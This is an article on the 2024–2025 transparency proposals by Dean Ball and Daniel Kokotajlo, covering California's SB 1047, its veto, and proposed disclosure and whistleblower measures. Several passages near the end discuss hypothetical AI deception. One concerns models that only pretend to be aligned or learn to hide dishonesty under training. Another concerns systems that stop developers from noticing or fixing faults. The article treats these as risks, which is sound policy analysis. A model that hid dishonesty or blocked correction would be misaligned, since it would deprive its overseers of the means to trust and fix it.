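# Joint transparency proposals by AI safety advocates and deregulation-minded analysts, 2024 to 2025

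## The two camps and their dispute over California's SB 1047

Joint transparency proposals are plans to make the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems tell the public more about them, written by people who otherwise disagree about how far governments should regulate AI. An early one, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), appeared in TIME that October. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it after taking opposite sides on SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024. More proposals followed in 2025, and several states have since passed disclosure laws.

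Kokotajlo is one of the AI safety advocates, who believe advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want binding duties on its developers. Ball is a deregulation-minded analyst who distrusts prescriptive rules for technology and prefers to rely on existing law, markets and self-governance.

### Frontier developers and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Kokotajlo had in mind OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, which by 2024 did much of the leading research and rarely published it. Some of these companies did voluntarily publish safety documents, and much of the later argument concerns which of those documents the law should require.

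A safety framework is a developer's published plan to test for and reduce catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and committed the company to pause if its models advanced faster than the safeguards their level required. A model card, or system card, accompanies a particular model and describes its capabilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI's August 2024 card for GPT-4o rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action.

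A model spec states how a developer intends its models to behave and which instructions take priority. OpenAI published one in May 2024 that ranked its own rules first, then the instructions of businesses building on its models, then the wishes of users. Anthropic had a comparable document, the "constitution" it used to train its Claude models.

The safety case was the least established of these documents and, for frontier models, was mainly a research idea in 2024. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system will not cause a catastrophe. A March 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, which Ball and Kokotajlo linked to, set out the arguments a developer might use. The simplest is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. For a stronger model, the developer would have to show that its controls would work or that the model itself could be trusted.

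### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if it exceeded a training-compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

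Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", in effect a compulsory safety framework. It had to publish a redacted copy and follow the protocol as written. Before release it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill defined critical harms as:

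- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- death, injury or property loss on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

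The bill's central requirement was that developers take "reasonable care", the usual standard of negligence law, to keep models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If such a risk remained, the developer could not release the model. To judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

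Developers would also have had to hire an auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Only the attorney general could have sued under the act's main enforcement section. A developer's first safety violation could have brought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later violations up to 30%. For a model at the $100 million floor, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The penalties required actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could have sought a court order without any of these conditions.

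SB 1047's broad whistleblower protection barred developers from silencing or punishing an employee who went to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the company was violating the bill's safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees who reported such a risk were protected even if the employer had broken no law and the model fell below the bill's thresholds.

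### Kokotajlo and the case for the bill

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years, forecasting the course of AI and writing about how the company should test its models for dangerous capabilities. He left in April 2024. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he explained that he had gradually lost hope that the company would responsibly handle artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work.

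When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign exit papers containing a non-disparagement clause. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity. His equity made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. When the terms became public, OpenAI changed its policy, and he kept the equity.

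Kokotajlo then helped organise an open letter from AI company employees. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how little specific wrongdoing the group had alleged. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint was that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also noted that confidentiality agreements may explain why the group gave so few specifics. For someone in Kokotajlo's position, that is an argument for whistleblower protection, because outsiders cannot assess information that insiders are barred from sharing.

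In August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), both former OpenAI employees, urged California to pass SB 1047. They contrasted OpenAI, which lobbied against the bill, with Anthropic, which had asked for changes and then judged that complying was feasible.

Supporters of the bill started from the companies' own promises. In ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener described the bill as codifying commitments that large AI companies had already made. A company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it wants, and competition gives it reasons to do so. Wiener also told KQED that people were already attempting the harms in the bill, such as attacks on the electric grid, and that large models could make them easier.

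One alternative to the bill was for the state to wait and punish misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who backed the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a company has built a dangerous system, rules about its use are nearly worthless because nobody can enforce them on the users or the system itself. His argument is strong if models can do catastrophic damage faster than courts can respond, but much weaker if their dangers grow slowly and visibly. In 2024 the two camps had no agreed evidence on which was true.

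### Ball and the case against it

Ball attacked the bill the week it was introduced, in his newsletter essay *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. He worked at the Hoover Institution at the time, and by June he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. The bill's February text was much harsher than the final version. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to either certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude" any hazardous capability, or accept a long list of state controls.

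To show why nobody could honestly give that assurance, Ball played a hacker with poor English who was pretending to be the IT director of a wastewater plant. He told GPT-4 that he needed all employees to reset their passwords, and it wrote an email that looked harmless but was ready to use in a phishing attack. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), he asked whether Apple's founders would have started the company if doing so had meant guaranteeing, at the risk of jail, that nobody would commit serious crimes with their computers.

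In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised a related objection about liability, comparing AI with cars. People blame a driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at a phone, but not one who does so because the brakes failed on a well-maintained car. Courts can make this distinction because engineers know what makes a car safe. They argued that no comparable knowledge existed for general-purpose AI, so developers would not know what a duty of reasonable care required. The problem was worst, in their view, for open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and alter, including to remove safety features.

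In the longer term, Ball worried about political pressure on regulators. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* argued that a regulator set up to prevent catastrophes might find few to prevent and would look for other work. If parents began to leave public schools for AI tutors, for example, teachers' unions and their allies in the legislature would press the agency to find fault with the models, and the agency would have every reason to comply because it wanted to secure its budget. One reader commented on the essay that without modest rules now, the first scandal would lead to worse rules, written in a panic and open to the same pressures. Ball was predicting how institutions would behave, so a careful statute could reduce the danger he described without removing it.

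Legislators met several of these objections. They replaced certification under penalty of perjury with a standard of reasonable care. Ball had also warned that the regulator could lower the fine-tuning threshold at will, and they set a $10 million minimum for it. In a discussion of the veto, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Ball traced many of the late changes to a letter from Anthropic and called publishing safety plans a good idea. He still thought that nobody knew what "reasonable care" or "materially enable" would mean in practice, and he could not see how open-weight models that were far more capable could exist under the bill.

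By then Ball and Rozenshtein had also proposed that Congress preempt, or override, state rules on the development of AI models. They would have left states free to regulate many uses of AI, and they did not rule out federal rules on models. They argued that a California law would in practice bind the whole country, though most Americans cannot vote in California.

Ball then turned the idea into draft legislation with Brian Chau of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future and the lawyer Van Lindberg. Their 2024 draft would have blocked state laws they regarded as bans on open research and publishing, including SB 1047. It also presumed that a model's user, not its developer, is responsible for misuse. A developer might share the blame if the user showed that the harm came from a failure of the model. States would have kept their laws on fraud, deepfakes and AI in particular industries. Alliance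 for the Future's *Research-Level Pre-Emption for Artificial Intelligence Models*, a brief for what appears to be the same draft, called it the BALANCE AI Act.

### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' premise. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of large models. He concluded that any framework had to rest on empirical analysis of where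 AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

Rozenshtein found the message puzzling because its complaint that the bill missed small models is a reason for a wider bill, while its praise of innovation is a reason against one. The drafting history makes the message odder. The February text had covered smaller models that matched the performance of large ones, and Ball had attacked it for that because it would apply to startups and open-source projects. The final bill dropped the provision, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) treats this change as the political process weakening the bill.

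The message makes more sense as a preference for regulating AI by where and how people use it. That approach did not reassure Ball, who feared it would create separate rules for every trade from dentistry to plumbing.

### Disagreements inside each camp

Rozenshtein, Ball's ally on preemption, favoured sector-by-sector rules. Ball preferred to start from existing law, such as fraud and negligence law, and add to it only after a demonstrated harm. Others on his side went further. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) argued that Congress should block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, in later testimony to Congress, complained of a "confusing patchwork" of state proposals and cited Colorado's AI law, which governs businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. In *Block SB 1047*, Chau called the Center for AI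 Safety, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, an extremist organisation. Ball thought some of the attacks on Wiener and the bill's drafters were unfair, and said the risks of AI were serious.

Supporters of the bill also held differing views. Ball recalled that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%. Elon Musk, who usually opposes regulation, backed the bill, and Anthropic judged it good on balance only after winning amendments. Anthropic had wanted liability to be based on harm and objected to heavy penalties for procedural breaches. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic requested.

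Party allegiance explains even less of the dispute. SB 1047's author and the governor who vetoed it were both Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, all Democratic members of Congress from California, opposed the bill. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI* also lists the Stanford computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng among the critics. The law professor Kevin Frazier was sympathetic to many of the safety arguments but wanted Congress to act on them. He observed that support for the bill had nonetheless become a litmus test for belonging to the AI safety community.

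## The four disclosure measures Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in October 2024

Ball and Kokotajlo published their op-ed in TIME on October 15, 2024, sixteen days after Newsom's veto. They wrote that they still disagreed about the merits of SB 1047, but that in private conversation they had found wide agreement about the current state of AI. They proposed four measures for frontier developers:

- Announce when a model in development reaches a major new capability.
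- Publish the model spec, or whatever document sets out how the company wants its models to behave.
- Publish safety cases.
- Operate under whistleblower protections like those in SB 1047.

Each measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment. Ball and Kokotajlo thought any one of them would help by itself.

### The argument for disclosure

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how capable AI will become over the next decade. Some forecasters expect something like another word processor, and others expect machines more capable than people. Developers train neural networks instead of programming them, so the results can surprise even the people who build them.
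2. The best evidence increasingly sits inside a few companies that rarely publish their research.
3. Those companies want AI policy to be democratic, but the public cannot deliberate about technology it knows nothing about. It might pass harmful laws, or do nothing when it ought to act.
4. A company could build a system of world-changing power almost entirely in secret, with only its own staff and perhaps a few senior officials aware of it. That would be incompatible with a republican form of government.

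Ball and Kokotajlo concluded that developers should tell the public what their systems can do. They added that transparency has fewer drawbacks than other regulation and is more likely to win broad support.

The proposed disclosures would only partly reduce uncertainty about AI progress, because the public would learn what this year's models can do but still have to guess about next year's. In an interview he and Ball gave to The Cognitive Revolution, Kokotajlo said he could forecast AI much better if he knew exactly how Anthropic had trained its computer-using agent and how OpenAI had trained its o1 model. The op-ed's proposal would let companies keep those details private.

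The op-ed gave little evidence of how far outsiders lag behind insiders. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from April 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and the public hearing of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86*, quoted a claim that the gap between companies' internal and public models was large and growing. He doubted that companies in close competition were holding back a much stronger model for long, but he suspected they knew more than they disclosed about getting the most out of the models they had.

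Californians had just spent seven months deliberating over SB 1047, so the claim that deliberation is "impossible" without inside knowledge goes too far. A more defensible claim is that deliberation suffers without it. Ball said in the interview that even very well-informed people often end up arguing about what is going on inside the companies, and disclosure could settle some of those arguments. It would not settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo over how far to trust a regulator.

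In a 2025 essay, Kokotajlo described how the secrecy in the fourth premise might come about. The leaders of a company with artificial general intelligence would keep it secret because they feared a public backlash, rivals speeding up and the government shutting them down. They would tell the White House, partly so that a whistleblower could not turn the White House against them, and a few dozen people would then judge whether the system was trustworthy. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. Ball similarly feared a superintelligence available to the CIA and a couple of well-connected firms but not to ordinary people.

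This scenario assumes that a company would gain more from keeping such a system to itself than from selling access to it. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that secrecy would be difficult if training required millions of interactions with customers. Even if the scenario is right, disclosure only partly solves the problem, because people can know about a powerful system and still have no say over it.

Ball and Kokotajlo asserted that transparency has fewer drawbacks but gave little argument for this. The obvious drawback is that announcements could make rivals hurry. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but by 2025 he thought rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. His answer is more convincing for foreign intelligence services than for American competitors, which may not be spying on each other and could learn from an announcement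 that a capability is within reach.

Mowshowitz praised the op-ed and called its measures the least one could do. In response, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused most of the AI safety movement of trying to centralise AI in a few opaque companies. Mowshowitz thought this was a strange objection, since the plan was meant to make large companies less opaque and an opponent of SB 1047 had co-written it.

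### Announcing a new capability

Under this measure, a developer would tell the public when it first observed that a model had reached a "novel and major capability". The developer's own safety framework would determine which capabilities counted. The developer would not have to disclose how it had achieved the capability. It could also stay anonymous if the federal government's AI Safety Institute made the announcement.

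In the interview, Ball gave the example of Anthropic, whose models were then at level 2 of its framework. If the company became convinced that a model had reached level 3, the public would learn of it. He added that developers would therefore have to publish a safety framework, which most but not all had done. The op-ed only implied this requirement, although the announcements would mean very little without it.

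Relying on each company's framework spares legislators from defining dangerous capabilities, which Ball doubted they could do well. It also lets each company choose its own threshold for disclosure. A developer with vague or very high thresholds would announce less than a careful competitor, and readers could not easily compare announcements from different companies. Anonymity would make comparison even harder, because a reader who does not know which company crossed a threshold cannot look up that threshold. With only four companies under consideration, rivals might guess the name anyway.

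The timing of disclosure is also unclear, as Anthropic's procedure at the time shows. The company put a new version of its framework into effect on the day the op-ed appeared. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes two thresholds, one for autonomous AI research and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After thorough testing, staff could write a report arguing that a new model was sufficiently below both thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then approve or reject the report. A worrying test result could come well before that decision, and Ball and Kokotajlo did not specify which of the two would trigger disclosure. They also set no deadline and did not cover the case in which testers can show neither that a model has crossed a threshold nor that it is safely below.

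The term "novel" is similarly ambiguous. A company that reaches a capability another has already announced may or may not have to announce it publicly too.

In his 2025 essay, Kokotajlo suggested a more mechanical trigger for disclosure. Once a company's models reached a set score on chosen benchmarks, the company would publish its best internal results on every capability measure of interest. This would leave less to the company's judgement, though somebody would still have to choose the benchmarks. His group's ideas later became far more ambitious. Its 2026 *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* discusses who should see algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to data centres.

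### Publishing the model spec

OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution were already public, and Anthropic had also published Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions the company gives the model. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted regulation, voluntary commitments or industry standards to make publishing such documents normal.

Publication would let users tell whether a model's behaviour was intended, and let researchers collect unintended cases to study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It would also help people notice and fix problems quickly, as it does with open-source code. Ball and Kokotajlo considered the democratic reason most important, that people have a right to know which goals and principles companies train AI systems to follow as these systems become more powerful and spread through the economy and government.

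In the interview, Kokotajlo gave the example of Google's Gemini, which had hidden instructions to put racially diverse people into pictures even when users did not want that. He found this funny at current levels of capability, but it frightened him to imagine everyone consulting a far more capable system whose real instructions only a handful of people knew.

The argument for disclosing intended behaviour is strong, because without that disclosure an outsider who gets a strange answer from a model can't tell whether it is a fault or a policy. When OpenAI first published its spec, Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* listed this among the reasons to welcome it, and added that outsiders could check whether the company had met it.

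The comparison with open-source code is less exact. A programmer who reads source code can find the actual error, because the code is the program itself. A model spec describes how the developer hopes the model will behave, and the model may behave differently. The democratic argument for publication would hold even if no reader ever found a mistake, because it does not depend on publication making anything safer.

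OpenAI later described its spec in similar terms, writing in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wanted users, researchers, policymakers and the wider public to be able to read how it intends its models to behave.

Ball and Kokotajlo did not discuss redactions here, nor did they require the published document to be complete or a company to keep publishing. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* saw the danger in the last two omissions. An OpenAI researcher had assured Mowshowitz that the public spec was the full one. The commenter replied that, without a commitment to keep it that way, OpenAI could start using a secret spec the next year without breaking a promise. The commenter also worried that a public chatbot might follow an admirable spec while a stronger model, deployed only internally to handle the company's research, security and lobbying, followed one that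 put the company's interests first.

A company can also depart from its published spec through system prompts, which can change a model's behaviour without new training. OpenAI partly addressed this in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, where it committed to further transparency when it adapts its models' behaviour in significant ways, for example through system messages. The commitment is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which changes are significant.

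### Publishing safety cases

A developer would publish its explanation of how its models will pursue the intended goals and obey the intended principles, or "at least" its reasons for thinking they will not cause a catastrophe. The second option is much easier to satisfy because a developer could argue that a model is too weak or too well contained to do great harm, whatever its goals.

The safety cases would cover internal models, so the public could learn about systems that a company had not released and might never release. Ball and Kokotajlo did not specify when a developer would have to publish. The date matters for internal models because a company might use a new system in its own research long before any customer sees it.

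Developers could redact the public version, because a safety case might contain sensitive intellectual property. California's SB 1047 was stricter, allowing redactions to safety protocols only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information already confidential by law. It also let the attorney general demand the full text. Ball and Kokotajlo set no test for redactions and gave nobody a right to see the unredacted version.

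No regulator would approve or reject a safety case, whereas SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted scientists and the public to evaluate the documents and offer feedback. Kokotajlo's reasons came partly from his time at OpenAI, where he used to raise the worry over lunch that a model might only pretend to be aligned. Some colleagues took this seriously, some told him that a planned technique would deal with it, and others dismissed it. He wanted academics to take part in that argument.

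Kokotajlo expected safety cases to start small. He thought a paragraph explaining that the model was too weak to take over the world would be enough for GPT-4. As models improved, he expected the public to ask harder questions. A company's press office would pass them to the technical staff, and the answers would grow into many pages of experiments. Ball understood "safety case" somewhat differently, as an argument that a particular model complies with the company's safety framework.

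Kokotajlo's cycle works only if the company cares what outsiders think and tells them the truth. Mowshowitz also wanted a way to intervene if the disclosures revealed something unacceptable, and a way to verify that the company's answers were honest and complete. Kokotajlo took a step towards verification in his 2025 essay, where he suggested that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they were still using internally, so that critics could test claims as well as read them.

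A voluntary counterpart to this measure existed from the day of the op-ed. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to release key materials about the evaluation and deployment of its models, with sensitive information removed, and to consult outside experts. By July 2026, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had separate provisions for publishing "risk reports", redacting them and having outsiders review them.

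### Protecting whistleblowers

Ball and Kokotajlo thought the whistleblower section of SB 1047 had "ended up reasonably close to the ideal", and they proposed its latest text as a starting point for discussion. In the interview, Ball said this measure was essential because a government that does not audit or investigate companies depends on employees to report that a company has departed from its published safety plan.

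The bill defined employees broadly, including corporate officers, contractors, and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, update complainants monthly, and share each complaint at least quarterly with officers and directors it did not implicate.

SB 1047 gave employees no new right to go to the press, but the state officials who received a complaint could publish it, or a summary, if they judged that to be in the public interest. Ball and Kokotajlo both favoured reports to officials over public disclosure. Ball pointed out that an employee often cannot substantiate an allegation without revealing company secrets, so the law should protect private reports to a government office. The op-ed did not specify which office, but in the interview Ball mentioned two federal ones, the Department of Justice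 and the AI Safety Institute, whereas SB 1047 named California officials.

Copying SB 1047's whistleblower section into a new law would take some redrafting. The section would have protected employees who reported breaches of the bill's own safety duties, which never became law because the bill was vetoed. Its protection for employees who report an unreasonable risk of critical harm could work without those duties.

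Whistleblower protection is also the hardest measure to turn into a voluntary commitment. A company can promise not to punish staff who speak to officials, but it can withdraw that promise, and it cannot give a public office the power to investigate. Anthropic's policy encouraged employees to report possible noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but that officer works for Anthropic. If the other disclosures were voluntary too, an employee who reported a broken promise might not be reporting a breach of any law. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted whistleblowers to hold companies to "their own commitments", which would require a legislature to explicitly protect reports of broken commitments.

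### A hypothetical: a model crosses a biological-weapons threshold

Suppose that California has enacted all four measures, taking the whistleblower section unchanged from SB 1047, and that a developer's safety framework has a threshold for models that could meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Partway through training, the company's testers find that a new model has crossed it.

The company has to announce the result, so the public learns that a model with this capability exists, perhaps months earlier than it otherwise would. Legislators who thought such systems were years away would have to reconsider. But the announcement need not reveal how the company trained the model, how well the model scored, whether its weights could be stolen, or whether the company plans to release it. If the AI Safety Institute publishes the news without naming the company, people cannot check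 what the threshold was.

The model spec probably adds nothing new at this point, because the company published it earlier. According to the spec, the company wants its models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and no customer's instructions may override this. The spec cannot show whether the half-trained model does refuse, or whether it still refuses after a determined user rephrases the request a hundred times. The spec may not apply to the version that staff use internally.

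The safety case is more informative. The company can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, so it has to rely on its safeguards. It might describe how it guards the weights, filters requests and limits which employees can use the model. Outside scientists could find flaws in that reasoning. They would have more difficulty checking the evidence, because the company has good reason to withhold the details of its biological tests and security, which critics would need most. Even if the scientists conclude that the safeguards are inadequate, the company can still continue training and release the model.

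Suppose an engineer discovers that the company never installed the security described in its safety case. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, she can take her evidence to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and the company cannot legally punish her for it. Those officials then decide whether to tell the public.

She has less legal protection if she knows only that the company delayed its announcement for two months. SB 1047 contained no duty to announce capabilities, so its whistleblower section would not cover that complaint by itself. She would have to rely on California's older protections for employees who report violations of the law. If the company had made only a voluntary commitment to announce, those protections might not help her either.

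### No duty to report incidents

The op-ed's proposals would not require a company to tell anyone if thieves copied its model's weights. The capability announcement concerns what a model can do, so a theft would not trigger it. The theft might still come to light through a revised safety case, if the company wrote one, or through an employee.

SB 1047 included a 72-hour rule for reporting safety incidents. It covered theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, and unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm, provided the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Ball and Kokotajlo carried over the bill's whistleblower section but proposed no general duty to report incidents. Later state laws added one. According to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in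 SB 53*, California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

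## What each author conceded, and the objections they answered

Ball and Kokotajlo's TIME op-ed set out what they agreed on but gave few of their reasons. They explained more in a joint interview of nearly two hours with Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, recorded shortly before the November 2024 US presidential election. Labenz had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI two years earlier and had become worried, but he had no guidance from the company on how to raise a concern and feared losing his access if he went to its board. He supported the four measures and spent much of the interview looking for ways a company could defeat them.

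### A shared fear of concentrated control

Both men fear that a few people will end up controlling very capable AI. Kokotajlo thinks the economics of the technology make this more likely. A company spends billions of dollars on one training run and gets a model that it can copy cheaply, so whoever owns the computing cluster controls every copy. Past dictators never had complete control because they depended on soldiers who had ties to the rest of society. The owner of an army of obedient AI systems would not face that limit. Solving alignment would therefore make this particular danger worse, because the systems would do exactly what their owner wanted.

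Ball disagreed with some of the details but agreed about the danger. He predicted that within four years he would be able to start 10,000 expert-level AI agents from his laptop at little cost. Kokotajlo answered that such agents might well exist by then, but inside a joint project of a large company and the government, and that Ball might have no access to them. Ball said that kind of fear had led him to start writing about AI and to defend open-weight models so hard, since a small group cannot keep a model to itself if anyone can download it. Kokotajlo had once opposed releasing artificial general intelligence openly but had recently become more sympathetic to the idea for the same reason.

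This fear leads both to support disclosure, but their reasoning differs. Ball doubts that anyone can write good rules for a period of such rapid change. He thinks the law can still make people better informed, and that better information gives legislators, companies and employees better incentives. Kokotajlo expects a handful of executives and officials to make enormously important decisions in private, and he wants outsiders to know enough to object.

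In his 2025 essay for AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo conceded that with disclosure the same small, biased group would still make the decisions, though a wider range of people would join the argument. One reader thought even this too hopeful. If developers went public and tried to set up a democratic process for choosing an AI's goals, the reader expected that the US government would take over the process or that it would produce a nearly random result. This is a serious objection to disclosure as a cure for concentrated power, but it has less force if disclosure is meant as a warning, which would at least give Congress, courts and voters a chance to act before a company finished building the system.

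### What Ball gave up

In April 2024, Ball described two scenarios behind SB 1047 as science fiction written into law: models that commit crimes autonomously, and weights that "escape" from data centres (*Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, Marginal Revolution, 2024). Six months later, he recommended the bill's whistleblower section, which would have protected employees who reported risks of that kind.

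Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster was one influence on Ball. In 2021 Kokotajlo had published "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Ball found its chapter on 2024 strikingly accurate and said he therefore could not easily dismiss Kokotajlo's scenarios of catastrophe. Kokotajlo was more willing than Ball to point out the forecast's errors. He had predicted far more AI-driven propaganda and censorship than he could see by 2024, because he had assumed that people would promptly do whatever became technically possible. That mistake supports one of Ball's reasons for calm, that institutions adopt new technology slowly.

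The models released that autumn also changed Ball's mind. He had already suspected that highly capable AI was close, but had not trusted the hunch enough to base policy on it. Then OpenAI released o1, and Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Anthropic had trained Claude on desktop screens, so Ball tested it by asking it to operate his iPhone through a window on his Mac. It succeeded, though imperfectly. He concluded that most of the remaining obstacles were in engineering and geopolitics, and that policymakers should plan accordingly.

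Ball made the narrow concession that the law could require disclosures, with protected whistleblowers in place of government auditors. He wanted AI companies to be able to revise their published safety plans, or depart from them and explain why, because so much changes inside these companies in a year. He admitted that much of this would be hard to write into a statute.

He did not accept that officials should judge whether a plan was good enough. He thought companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years. He also worried about "socializing" their intellectual property, which he thought would upset their incentives and could harm national security and American competitiveness. The proposal's limits on what companies had to reveal reflect that worry.

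Ball also said researchers should be freer to talk candidly in public about what they saw happening, in a personal capacity and without revealing company secrets. He and Kokotajlo had left this idea out of the op-ed. Kokotajlo's 2025 essay contains a bolder version, in which companies encourage employees to post criticism of a safety case and do not vet the posts first.

### What Kokotajlo gave up

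Kokotajlo still wanted regulation that would move decisions about frontier AI from companies to the government and the public, and he did not renounce SB 1047. But he said that if lawmakers mandated only one thing, it should be the transparency measures. He also accepted weak versions of them, in which safety cases would begin with almost no required content and no official would decide whether they were adequate.

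On whistleblowing, Kokotajlo was willing to accept less than SB 1047 offered. The bill would have barred companies from retaliating. In the interview, he said a company could still fire the employee, and that what mattered was whether the employee was breaking the law by speaking. Ball likewise described the protection as one against later lawsuits. Kokotajlo was drawing on his departure from OpenAI, when some people advised him to sign the exit papers and criticise the company anyway, because it would not dare to sue. He wanted to be legally in the clear, partly from fear and partly on principle, and he thought many others would feel the same. Still, an engineer who depends on her salary will care a great deal whether the law also stops her employer from firing her. Kokotajlo and Ball had proposed that stronger protection in print by starting from SB 1047's text.

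Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 when Kokotajlo and Ball published their proposal, so Kokotajlo was postponing demands he had no immediate prospect of winning. Ball had opposed the bill and had less need of a deal, so his acceptance of legal duties is the more surprising concession, although he had called publishing safety plans a good idea soon after the veto.

### Whether trial and error can fix alignment

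Ball is inclined to think people can get alignment to work, if imperfectly, by fixing faults as they appear. Kokotajlo accepts this for models like GPT-4, because if training fails to make such a model honest, it will give users made-up links and the company will learn that its method did not work.

Kokotajlo compared the situation with SpaceX, which he follows as a fan without inside knowledge. The company can clear the area, launch an uncrewed Starship, see whether it explodes and learn from the result. He assumed that it takes far more care before it puts people on a rocket. He thinks AI companies will have to become more careful in the same way at around the level of artificial general intelligence, when they are about to put a system in charge of their data centres and research, and the president may want it for cyberattacks or military advice.

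In his 2025 essay he wrote that learning from failure might stop working at that point, because some alignment failures would lead a system to prevent its developers from noticing or fixing them. In the interview he described a company that catches its model being dishonest and penalises every dishonest answer it detects until it detects no more. The model may have become honest or just better at hiding its dishonesty, and the company cannot tell which from the test it is using.

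Ball conceded that neither he nor Kokotajlo knew which kind of problem alignment was, and that Kokotajlo had made the most compelling case he had heard against muddling through. He said even well-meaning companies had an incentive to assume the easier answer, because engineering their way past each obstacle had worked for everything else. He wanted companies to have reasons to investigate the question, since only they could do so rigorously.

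Kokotajlo's own evidence of poor preparation came from OpenAI. As far as he knew, the closest thing the company had to a technical plan for aligning artificial general intelligence was a two- or three-page appendix to a 2023 paper by its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems. The paper studied "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The appendix sketched a way to turn a pre-trained model into a reliable judge of honesty and helpfulness, which would then help train a powerful agent. Kokotajlo said basically everybody he had talked to thought the plan would probably fail.

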